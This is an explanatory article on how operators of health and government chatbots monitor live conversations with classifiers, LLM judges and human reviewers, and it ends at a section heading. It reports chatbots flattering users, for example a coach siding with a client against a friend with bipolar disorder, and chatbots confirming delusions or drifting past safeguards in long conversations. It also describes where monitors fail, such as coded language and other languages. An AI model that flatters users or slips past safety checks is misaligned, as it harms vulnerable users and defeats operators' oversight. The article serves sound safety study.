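# Monitoring live conversations with health and public-information chatbots: automated checks and human review

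## What is monitored, and why software and people share the work

Monitoring a chatbot means checking its live conversations with users for signs of harm. People now ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, taxes and benefits, and the companies, charities and government departments that run these services need to know when a conversation goes wrong. They divide the work between software, which scores messages as they arrive, and a small number of people, who read some of the conversations and decide what to do about them.

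### Four kinds of assistant

An operator's options for handling a bad conversation depend a good deal on the kind of service it runs. People use general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for any purpose, including health. OpenAI sometimes encounters users in serious mental and emotional distress, as it acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and no clinician is responsible for them.

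Purpose-built mental health tools are closer to care. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot trained on psychotherapy data. Its developer, Slingshot AI, employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash directs people in crisis to outside help such as 988, the US crisis line. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. Its clients have a treating therapist whom the software can alert. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) described how the company oversaw about 350,000 of the coach's conversations in ten months.

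Symptom and maternal health assistants deal with medical emergencies. The non-profit Noora Health runs a WhatsApp service for families in India after they leave hospital, and its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that identifies queries calling for immediate in-person care. A second Indian system, described in *MATRI* (2026), writes most answers itself but replies to high-risk queries with expert-written templates.

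Official information services are the fourth kind. GOV.UK Chat, from the UK's Government Digital Service, answers questions using the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the chatbot 26,000 questions in two pilots, on matters from tax to visas. The service has since opened to users of the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users when Civil Service World published *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The usual worry with these services is that somebody will act on a wrong answer.

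### Three things to look for

A monitor may be looking for a user in danger, a harmful or false answer, or a threat to someone else. Each calls for different evidence and a different response.

When a user is in danger, the evidence is mostly in what the user writes, interpreted using what the operator knows about that user. Jagga and colleagues point out that a fever is a medical emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. Their rules treat reduced fetal movement as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. A message that omits the child's age or the month of pregnancy may therefore be impossible to classify correctly from its text alone. The response has to be quick and go to the user or to someone who can reach them, such as a crisis line, a nurse or a therapist.

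Harmful or false answers appear in the chatbot's messages, while the user's messages may be unremarkable. Scult and colleagues give a mock conversation in which a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach agrees at every turn, calls the friendship unhealthy and suggests distance. A program that looks for suicidal intent would not flag anything the client writes. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade conversations against written criteria, rated the coach's part unacceptable on three counts, including flattery of the client's view.

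To catch an error like that, the checker needs to compare the answer with a standard, such as a clinical guideline or an official web page. The operator can block a bad answer before the user sees it. GOV.UK Chat has a check for this purpose, which the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls a "post-generation" guardrail. If the fault is systematic, the operator also needs to change the system. When Grow Therapy's reviewers found the coach siding with clients in real conversations too, the company reduced how much earlier conversation the model could draw on.

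Threats to someone else are harder to judge, because the person at risk is absent and the user may be writing a novel or venting. The judgment depends on the user's intent, which often becomes clear only slowly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can look harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. It adds that a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. The response is also very different, since the operator may close the account or call the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported that the company gave no baseline for that figure, so it is hard to tell whether 200 is many or few.

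The same company can treat two of these risks differently. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. One conversation can also involve two of the problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that ChatGPT might at first correctly point a suicidal user to a hotline but, after many more messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

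### One conversation, start to finish

This conversation is invented, but most of the steps have counterparts at Slingshot AI or Grow Therapy. A woman opens a mental health app at eleven at night and writes that she cannot sleep after a quarrel with her sister. In her fourth message, she says she has given her cat to a neighbour. In her twelfth, she writes, "I'm just tired of being here."

Two programs receive that message at the same moment. One writes the reply. The other is a classifier, which scores a message or conversation for one kind of risk, in this case suicidal intent. It returns 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this is above the operator's threshold of 0.70, the software flags the conversation to show that it may need action or human review. The message about the cat had scored 0.31 and was not flagged.

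Within seconds, and without anyone's approval, the app shows the number of a crisis line and the chatbot asks her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. She answers, "Sometimes, but not tonight."

Meanwhile, her conversation joins a review queue, where the highest scores come first. A clinician opens it the next morning and reads all of it. If "here" had meant her sister's flat, the clinician would have dismissed the flag. Instead, the clinician judges the risk to be real and passes the case to a colleague with the authority to contact the woman's therapist. Passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority to act is called escalation.

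Six weeks later the operator runs a random audit, in which people review conversations drawn at random, whether or not the software flagged them. Her conversation is one of them. A second clinician, who sees neither the score nor the first clinician's verdict, notices that a warning sign came eight messages before the software reacted. The finding is useful to whoever adjusts the classifier next, but it comes too late to help the user that night.

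Other services arrange the steps differently. At Noora Health, a nurse answers the query anyway, so review and response are nearly the same step. On ChatGPT, trained staff assess a flagged conversation and then dismiss it, act against the account or escalate it for closer investigation. Cases can also start with reports from users and outsiders instead of software, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

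### Before release and after; in the loop and on it

Monitoring happens after a chatbot is released, but it is easily confused with pre-release testing, partly because both may use the same LLM judges. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) places evaluations and deliberate attacks on the model before launch, and monitoring of actual use afterwards. Pre-release tests can only include cases that someone thought of.

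A detector can perform much worse on real queries than its first test results suggest. Noora Health put its first emergency detector into service after promising results on the initial test set, but the same design caught 56.5% of the 147 emergencies in a later set of 427 real queries labelled by two clinicians. Some published tests also reveal little about which system is safer, because every system does well on them. On one set of plainly unsafe requests, Ash and the general models that Stamatis and colleagues compared with it all responded appropriately nearly every time.

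The operator of a live service has to decide whether a person will approve each output before it takes effect (a human in the loop) or supervise the system and review selected cases while it runs by itself (a human on the loop). Scult and colleagues argue for the second arrangement, mainly because people are poor at watching for rare errors. They base their argument on research on attention and experience with one product, and did not test the two arrangements side by side. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy.

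Noora Health is closer to the first arrangement. Its nurses handle the queries themselves and can overrule the software's emergency label, so a nurse still sees an emergency that the software misses, though perhaps later than they should.

The phrase "human review" can also mean much less than either, such as members of the public checking the sources for answers to their own questions. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, used it this way in its official record of an earlier GOV.UK Chat test, which was limited to 2,000 users. Under the "human review" heading, DSIT wrote that users can see which pages informed an answer and are encouraged to check them.

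### Counting right and wrong flags

For any one risk, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the conversation contains the risk and whether the software flags the conversation. The counts below come from Stamatis and colleagues, who drew 600 Ash conversations at random and asked clinicians to read them without seeing the software's results. An LLM judge graded each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and three positive grades out of four counted as a flag.

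| | Clinicians found the risk | Clinicians found no risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flagged it** | Correct flag: 6 | False alarm: 5 |
| **Judge did not flag it** | Missed case: 0 | Correctly left alone: 589 |

The measures that recur in this field are all fractions of this table.

- The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain the risk: 6 of 600, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of truly risky conversations that the software flags: 6 of 6, or 100%. Engineers usually call it recall.
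- Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the software correctly leaves unflagged: 589 of 594, or 99.2%.
- Positive predictive value, which engineers call precision, is the share of flagged conversations that are truly risky: 6 of 11, or 55%.

The perfect sensitivity was measured on only six people, so the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, and the judge might miss almost half of risky conversations. Nearly half of the judge's flags are wrong, even though it is right about 99% of harmless conversations, because harmless conversations outnumber risky ones by 99 to 1. A small error rate on such a large group produces about as many false flags as there are real cases. For the same reason, precision measured on a prepared test set, such as the 90.9% that *MATRI* reports on 150 queries, will hold in live use only if emergencies are about as common there as in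 the test.

A missed case is a risky conversation that some step failed to catch, so any count of missed cases should specify which step. In the full set of 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the live classifier had missed. The chatbot had already given the user crisis resources in 77 of those. The classifier therefore missed at least 80 cases, while the audit found three that the whole system missed.

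### Why neither side manages alone

Volume is the first reason not to leave all the monitoring to people. Grow Therapy's total comes to roughly 1,160 conversations a day. At an assumed five minutes each, reading them all would take a dozen clinicians eight hours a day, weekends included. A company of that size could conceivably pay for this. But if clinicians also had to approve each reply before it was sent, clients would have to wait for answers, even at night, and would lose much of the benefit of a tool that is available between sessions. A general chatbot has too many conversations for people even to read them all afterward. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

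Software can handle the volume of conversations but is weak at judging context, which leads to both false alarms and missed risks. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations unnecessarily. One Ash user had explained to the chatbot a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not trigger, but the chatbot recognised the code from the earlier explanation and offered crisis resources.

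A person reading the whole conversation would probably have caught both mistakes. But in a system that relies on flags, reviewers usually see only what the software passes on, and when it passes on nothing, it is hard to tell where the failure occurred. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert came. OpenAI had said a year earlier that an alert about self-harm depends on both the software and trained reviewers detecting possible signs of it. The software may never have raised a flag, or someone may have read the conversation and decided not to tell the parent.

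## Automated checks during the conversation

In the invented conversation above, the classifier gave the message "I'm just tired of being here" a score of 0.78. The kind of detector determines how a program calculates such a score and what mistakes it is likely to make.

### How text becomes a score

The simplest detector is a keyword filter, which searches each message for listed words and phrases such as "kill myself". The score is 1 if it finds one and 0 if it does not. The filter takes very little computing power, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But it would miss "I'm just tired of being here", which contains nothing that belongs on the list, and it might wrongly flag "I died laughing". Some users also avoid the obvious words. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples "unalive" for suicide and "relief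 lines" for self-harm scars. An operator can add such terms to the list only after learning of them.

An embedding-based classifier can catch phrases that nobody listed. An embedding model converts the message into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the simplest version, a second program then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For example, a sum of 1.27 gives 0.78, and a sum of −0.80 gives 0.31, the score of the earlier message about the cat.

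The weights come from training on messages that people have labelled risky or harmless, so the classifier's accuracy depends on those examples. It will give "Tired of being here" a high score if similar messages were labelled risky. Slingshot AI trained Ash's classifier on real use of the product instead of examples invented by developers, which should help. Such a classifier can still confuse sentences that share most of their content, such as "I want to die" and "I used to want to die".

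An LLM judge works from written instructions, so the operator can change what it looks for by editing the text, without retraining it. These instructions can be detailed. One criterion in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, tells the judge to mark messages in which the user expresses explicit present or future intent to die or self-harm. It excludes past intent, figures of speech and violence against others, and includes a set of song lyrics as an example of what not to mark. Because the criterion requires explicit intent, a judge that followed it faithfully would not mark "I'm just tired of being here".

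A judge usually answers yes or no. To get a graded score, an operator can run it several times and count the positive answers, as Slingshot did with four runs per conversation. An operator can also read the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" just before writing its verdict. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *MindGuard*, with small language models they had trained for the purpose at Sword Health, a digital health company.

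The choice of model also affects how many flags an operator gets. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three LLM judges assessed the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. They disagreed on only 6.8%, but Claude flagged 16.2% and GPT-5 flagged 10.7%. An operator that switched from Claude to GPT-5 could see its review queue shrink by about a third with no change in its users.

### The user's message and the chatbot's answer

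Most detectors in this field check only the user's messages. Ash's classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies, and MindGuard scores only user messages. Checking user messages is a sensible way to find a person in danger, but it cannot catch a harmful reply from the chatbot.

Some operators therefore check both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. SonderMind (2026), a US mental health company, uses "input guardrails" on what people write to its assistant and "output guardrails" on the assistant's replies before they are sent. It has published 200 test conversations for the input guardrails and 100 for the output guardrails.

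Checking a chatbot's replies is a different task from detecting a crisis, and LLM judges can be surprisingly bad at even simple checks. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to write four rules for a chatbot's replies. One requires replies to include a crisis resource if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. An LLM judge then applied the rules to 294 replies. Of the 65 that already contained a crisis resource, the judge wrongly marked 55 as still needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55.

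The model could evidently recognise a crisis number but did not use that knowledge reliably when it had to apply all the rules at once. A keyword search for "988" or "911" avoids this problem, and Lyu and colleagues built a checker that uses one. The language model answers fifteen other factual questions about the conversation, and the checker then applies the rules mechanically, so anyone can trace a verdict to a particular rule and fact.

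This checker also raised more false crisis alarms than the judge, at a rate of 48.1% against 28.4%. When the model's answer about a fact is uncertain, the checker treats the dangerous answer as true. The two clinicians kept this policy after seeing its drawbacks. The experiment supports using exact matching for things that are literally in the text, but deciding whether a user is in crisis still requires interpretation.

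### One message and the whole conversation

A detector that checks one message at a time is fast and takes little compute, but many messages are ambiguous without the rest of the conversation. In an example that chatbot testers use, a request for a list of tall bridges could come from a tourist, but it could also be a sign of suicidal intent if the user has just mentioned losing a job.

Sword Health's MindGuard reads each new message together with everything that came before it. To test it, psychologists played clients in conversations with a chatbot, and other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the messages. When Farinhas and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged 6.6%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 8.4%, although it is fifteen times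 the size of the MindGuard model. Training on clinical distinctions, such as that between a past attempt and a present plan, seems to have mattered more than size. But the test contained only about 42 unsafe messages, so catching 95% of them instead of 90% means catching about two more.

The same system can score very differently on individual messages and on whole conversations. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a later Sword Health design on 400 simulated conversations labelled by psychologists. The design identified 92% of the conversations that contained a risk to the user or to others, but only 57% of the individual risky messages.

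Both figures can be true because one flag is enough to catch a conversation. If a conversation contained three risky messages and the system had an independent 57% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.43³). The chances are not independent, though, since someone who writes indirectly once will probably do so again. The system is also less than 92% likely to catch a conversation in which the user gives only one hint.

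An operator can instead wait until the conversation ends and have an LLM judge read all of it. Later messages often clarify earlier ones, which is why Farinhas and colleagues used such a judge to label their training data. But the judgment comes too late to help the chatbot respond during the conversation.

### How Ash checks for risk

Ash has two separate defences. The chatbot itself is trained to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-injury and to direct people to crisis services, and a classifier system runs independently beside it. Stamatis and colleagues describe the classifier system as a cascade, a series of checks in which one that needs little computing power screens everything and passes a small share to one that needs more.

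When a user sends Ash a message, an embedding-based model scores it. Slingshot tuned this model for high sensitivity, so it also flags many harmless messages. All flagged messages go to a slower LLM verifier, which is meant to filter out false alarms. If the verifier confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and a direct way to reach human support. Ash also enters a "risk mitigation mode", in which its replies receive closer safety monitoring for up to five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first.

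The verifier checks only the messages that the first model passes on, so it cannot recover any that the first model missed. The first check therefore has to be the sensitive one. Areias and colleagues tested a similar second stage, which they call a pass-gate, in their own system. On one public set of single messages, it cut the share of harmless messages flagged from 10.0% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. The gain was much smaller on Reddit posts about mental health, where false flags fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. Posts by people who are struggling but not in immediate danger are presumably harder to dismiss than ordinary messages.

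Ash's two defences work independently, so one can react when the other doesn't. A user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner while the chatbot continues the conversation as normal. Stamatis and colleagues consider this acceptable because the chatbot can stay with the subject while the banner provides a standard safeguard. In 77 audited conversations, only the chatbot reacted.

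The five-turn limit is harder to assess. It prevents one alarming remark from changing the rest of a long conversation, but someone who says "not tonight" and then changes the subject may still be at risk six messages later, when the classifier would have to detect the danger again. Stamatis and colleagues did not compare different limits.

### How Grow Therapy's coach checks for risk

Grow Therapy uses a language model for the live check from the start. Each client message goes to two models at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other assesses the message for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies. Scult and colleagues write that Grow Therapy chose this second model, which also receives the context it needs about the client, over a keyword filter.

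The safety model's result then determines what the client sees. If the model finds nothing, the coach's reply appears as usual. At a lower level of concern, the coach checks on the client's safety. For example, it may ask someone who describes fights with a partner whether they feel safe at home. If the client expresses active suicidal thoughts or seems to be in danger, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

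Running the two models in parallel keeps the check from slowing the conversation. Suppose the coach takes four seconds to write a reply and the safety model takes two to assess the message. If the coach had to wait for the safety check, the client would wait six seconds. In parallel, the client waits four, because the check finishes before the reply does. The check adds to the delay only when it takes longer than the reply, and then only by the difference. The drawback is that the company pays to generate some replies it never shows.

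This works only for checks on the client's message. A check on the coach's answer cannot begin until some of the answer has been written, so it nearly always adds to the wait. A service that normally displays an answer as the model writes it must either hold the text back or risk withdrawing something the client has already read.

Published measurements of the delay are scarce, and Scult and colleagues give none. Farinhas and colleagues consider large reasoning models too slow for live use in mental health services, so they trained small ones. Areias and colleagues put a reasoning model in their second stage, where it reads only flagged messages, but left its speed and computing requirements for later study. Ash shows its banner separately from the reply, so a slow verifier need not hold up the conversation, though the banner could appear after the user has read the chatbot's answer.

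### Banner, pause or a different reply

False alarms do more harm in some designs than in others. An unnecessary banner in Ash distracts users but lets them keep talking. Grow Therapy's coach pauses the conversation until a therapist acts, so the company's trouble with panic symptoms mattered. Clients can also avoid the pause by opening a general chatbot. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this but think clients value a supervised tool enough not to do it often. They base this view on experience and give no figures.

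Operators can combine these responses. SonderMind continues the conversation and adds resources when someone discloses a problem but is not in an active crisis. It blocks the conversation with a fixed message only in high-risk situations.

Sword Health's system changes the chatbot's reply by adding instructions to its prompt once the pass-gate confirms a risk. The instructions tell the chatbot to acknowledge what the user has said, name the safety concern, suggest a crisis service if the danger is imminent and stay in the conversation. Areias and colleagues tested replies with and without these instructions. Psychologists' ratings implied that OpenAI's GPT-5-chat responded properly about 63% of the time without them and 89% with them. For Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, the figure rose from 28% to 88%. The estimates are imprecise, the users were simulated, and most of the researchers work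 for Sword Health. The ratings covered only conversations with a real risk, so the results do not show how the instructions affect users flagged by mistake.

Stopping a conversation abruptly may itself do harm, which is one reason to prefer a better reply to a pause. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compares a hard refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. People who leave therapy early tend to do worse, and a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. Morrin concedes that none of this proves a particular chatbot rule is harmful. People who leave therapy early may differ from those who stay, and having a chatbot continue talking to someone in crisis also has risks. A trial comparing a pause with a supportive reply would be more informative than either analogy.

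### What the ASTRA study measured

The detectors described so far mostly look for danger in what the user writes. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested whether an LLM judge could assess both participants. The program, ASTRA, gives GPT-5-Chat a complete conversation and a prompt written by clinicians, and the model labels each of eight kinds of behaviour as present or absent. Four concern the user and four the chatbot, which the study calls the AI therapist.

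Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test. The plan was for about half to have 15 to 30 turns and the rest 31 to 60, and for half of the risky behaviour to be subtle, such as a remark that life is pointless. Two people labelled each conversation independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The team tested one version of the prompt on the first 50 conversations and a slightly revised version on the other 50. The table combines the two rounds, using counts calculated from the published rates.

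| Behaviour | Conversations caught | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 21 of 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 16 of 17 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| User: flirting | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| User: misusing the tool | 11 of 13 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Chatbot: mishandling self-harm | 17 of 23 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot: mishandling thoughts of harming others | 14 of 15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
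| Chatbot: flirting | 16 of 17 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot: rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks | 17 of 25 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, was at least 90% for every behaviour in both rounds. But because each behaviour was absent from most conversations, a check could have high accuracy and still miss many cases. A program that never flagged the chatbot for mishandling self-harm would have missed every case and still been right 77% of the time.

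ASTRA's sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00 across the two rounds. It was lowest for rude or inappropriate remarks by the chatbot in the second round, when ASTRA detected 6 of 11 cases. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.83. The drop from 0.79 in the first round may therefore be due to chance and does not show that the revised prompt was worse.

More worryingly, ASTRA missed 6 of the 23 conversations in which the chatbot had responded badly to thoughts of self-harm, although it recognised every user who expressed such thoughts. An operator that looked only at the user categories would conclude that the monitor was nearly perfect. The three judges in *aipsy-judge* similarly largely agreed on whether a crisis was present but disagreed more when they graded the response. An operator needs to know both whether a user has disclosed a crisis and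 whether the chatbot responded well, and the second is harder to judge.

Szoke cautions that the results do not show that ASTRA is ready for real services. Clinicians wrote every conversation and included thoughts of self-harm in about a fifth, far more than the 1% that reviewers found in Ash's random sample. As tested, the program also reads only finished conversations, so an operator could use it to learn what had gone wrong but not to interrupt a live chat.

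### Risk that builds slowly

Live checks can be late to recognise a risk. In 264 unsafe conversations, Areias and colleagues compared the first message their system flagged with the first message any psychologist had marked as risky. These were the same message in 146 conversations. The system was early in 5, one turn late in 37 and at least two turns late in 55. It apparently never flagged the other 21. Some of this lateness comes from the method of comparison, since a message counted as risky if even one psychologist marked it. When at least two psychologists judged a conversation unsafe, they agreed on where the risk began only 61% of the time.

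Warning signs can also be spread over several days. MindGuard and the later Sword Health system start afresh with each conversation, and Ash's closer monitoring ends with the session. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to fill this gap with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT can use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then answer a seemingly innocent request more carefully because of what the user wrote days earlier.

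In OpenAI's tests, which imitated difficult cases, these changes made safe responses more common. In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of cases without a safe response, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

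The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could do more damage than a wrong flag on one message, because it may affect how the chatbot responds to the same person in later conversations.

Morrin's main objection is to checks that look only for acute danger, however much context they read. A minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and others sleep less, withdraw from people or use the chatbot compulsively. Their conversations may contain no message that a safety check would count as dangerous. OpenAI's summaries do not solve the problem, since they too are for acute situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Morrin compares looking only for such end points to offering help with drinking only to people who already have jaundice.

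Morrin proposes tracking when the chatbot first confirms a false belief, whether it challenges the belief later, and how certain the user becomes. Some of this is already possible. Psychosis-bench, a set of twelve-turn test scenarios, uses an LLM judge to score at each stage how far a chatbot confirms a delusion, enables harm or tries to intervene. But some real cases involve hundreds of exchanges, and tests with simulated users can't measure effects on real people, such as lost sleep.

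The text of a conversation also can't always reveal a person's state of mind. Two people may write nearly the same thing in very different states, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and to link transcripts to health records with consent. This would be valuable for research but is a lot to ask of an operator that must decide within seconds whether to show a banner. Morrin accepts that checks for acute danger remain essential. The objection is strongest against a company that treats a low number of dangerous messages as proof that its users are well.

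### Coded language and languages other than English

In one test, a filter built on a language model caught most crisis messages written in coded language, which keyword filters handle poorly. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, tested their filter, a language model with clinical instructions, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them describing a crisis. It caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and missed nine. About 77 of the 900 crisis messages contained slang or disguised wording, so even if all nine misses were in that group, the filter caught at least 88% of it.

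However, language models had written the messages, so they contained only slang that such models already knew. New terms and private codes, like the colours and shapes that one Ash user invented, are a harder test. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source classifier from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, that scored 0.99 on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller set of indirect and coded messages that people had written, its sensitivity was about 0.89. It missed about one message in nine, which is a substantial failure rate for people who are deliberately hard to understand.

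General filters did much worse on the Verily messages. OpenAI's moderation model caught 41.9% of the crises and NVIDIA's caught 75.9%. But the messages also covered neglect, psychosis and other problems that not all of these products were designed to find. On a second set, made up of human-written messages about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's model caught 88.2%, NVIDIA's caught 90.7% and Verily's filter caught 98.2%. Operators should therefore check what a general filter covers before relying on it for health conversations.

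All of Nelson's messages were in English, and so is most of the clinical data available for training. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes that such data are rare in many other languages and cites earlier research that found clear gaps in performance between English and languages such as Bengali.

A detector used in another language may flag too many conversations as at risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested several small language models on calls in Levantine Arabic, the dialect of Lebanon and its neighbours. Some labelled every or nearly every call as at risk. One of these had a sensitivity of 100% but an accuracy of 52%, because 52% of the test calls really were at risk. Reporting only its sensitivity would have hidden its failure to distinguish those calls from the rest.

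Translating the text into English first could let an operator use a better-trained detector. In the Arabic study, translation could preserve performance, though the researchers want this confirmed on other data. Translation is less promising for languages with few digital resources. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), which studied emergency messages rather than mental health, found that translation quality collapsed in such languages. The language models' urgency ratings also varied widely when the same situation appeared in different languages, while people's ratings stayed consistent.

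A model's results can vary by language, even when the language has abundant data. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts and found that two widely used models assessed depression severity and stigma differently in the two languages. A threshold chosen with English conversations may therefore flag too many Chinese speakers or too few, and the operator will not know which until someone labels a sample of Chinese conversations.

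## Thresholds, false alarms and the cost of review

In the random sample of Ash conversations, nearly half of the flags were false alarms. This proportion rises as the risk becomes rarer, and an operator can calculate it from the base rate and the detector's sensitivity and specificity. It largely determines how many reviewers the operator needs and where to set the threshold.

### How many flags are real

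Suppose a service has N conversations and a share p of them contain the risk. A detector with sensitivity s correctly flags N × p × s conversations. If its specificity is t, it also wrongly flags a share 1 − t of the harmless ones, which comes to N × (1 − p) × (1 − t). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

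In their Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.16% for the LLM judge. A detector with these figures would miss nothing and flag only 0.84% of harmless conversations. The table shows the results for a million conversations at three base rates.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,316 | 55% |
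| 0.15% | 1,500 | 8,387 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8,399 | 1% |

The number of real cases falls a hundredfold across the rows, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row. The detector is equally accurate throughout, but at the lowest base rate a reviewer would read about 85 flagged conversations for each real case.

The same result is easier to see in odds. A flag from this detector is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a conversation is risky by s/(1 − t), or about 119. But at a base rate of 0.15% the odds start at 1 to 666, so a flag raises them only to 119 to 666, a probability of about 15%. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about as low as the base rate, which means a specificity of about 99.85%.

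The calculation assumes that specificity is the same across services, which may not be true. People talk to Ash about their mental health, so even its harmless conversations are often about distress. Most conversations with a general chatbot are about topics such as recipes or spreadsheets and should be easier to dismiss, so the same judge might raise fewer false alarms there.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the error rate applies to each message or each conversation. If a program wrongly flags 0.84% of harmless messages instead of conversations, a harmless conversation with 20 user messages has about a 16% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9916²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. An operator that reads "99% specificity" in a product description should ask whether the figure is per message or per conversation.

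### How common is suicidal intent on ChatGPT?

The middle row of the table takes its base rate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Bentley, Belli and colleagues put that at roughly 1.2 million people in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The estimate dates from October 2025 and still seems to be OpenAI's latest. Rijo expects the company to publish regular safety reports from early 2027, which may update it.

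OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, however, and the share of conversations may be much lower. If a million users each have ten conversations a week, and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal intent in one conversation each, then 0.15% of users are affected but only 0.015% of conversations. At that base rate, fewer than 2% of the example detector's flags would be correct. If each of the 1,500 raised the subject in three conversations, about 5% would be correct. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to choose between these cases, so 0.15% is only an illustration when applied to conversations.

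OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The estimate for users counts only explicit signs, so knowing how many messages people send is not enough to convert one figure into the other.

False alarms make the base rate hard to measure. If an operator counted the example detector's flags, it would conclude that 0.99% of conversations were risky when the true figure was 0.15%. It can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the true specificity were 99.26% instead of 99.16%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of 0.25%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers and that its estimates may change materially.

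### How many reviewers

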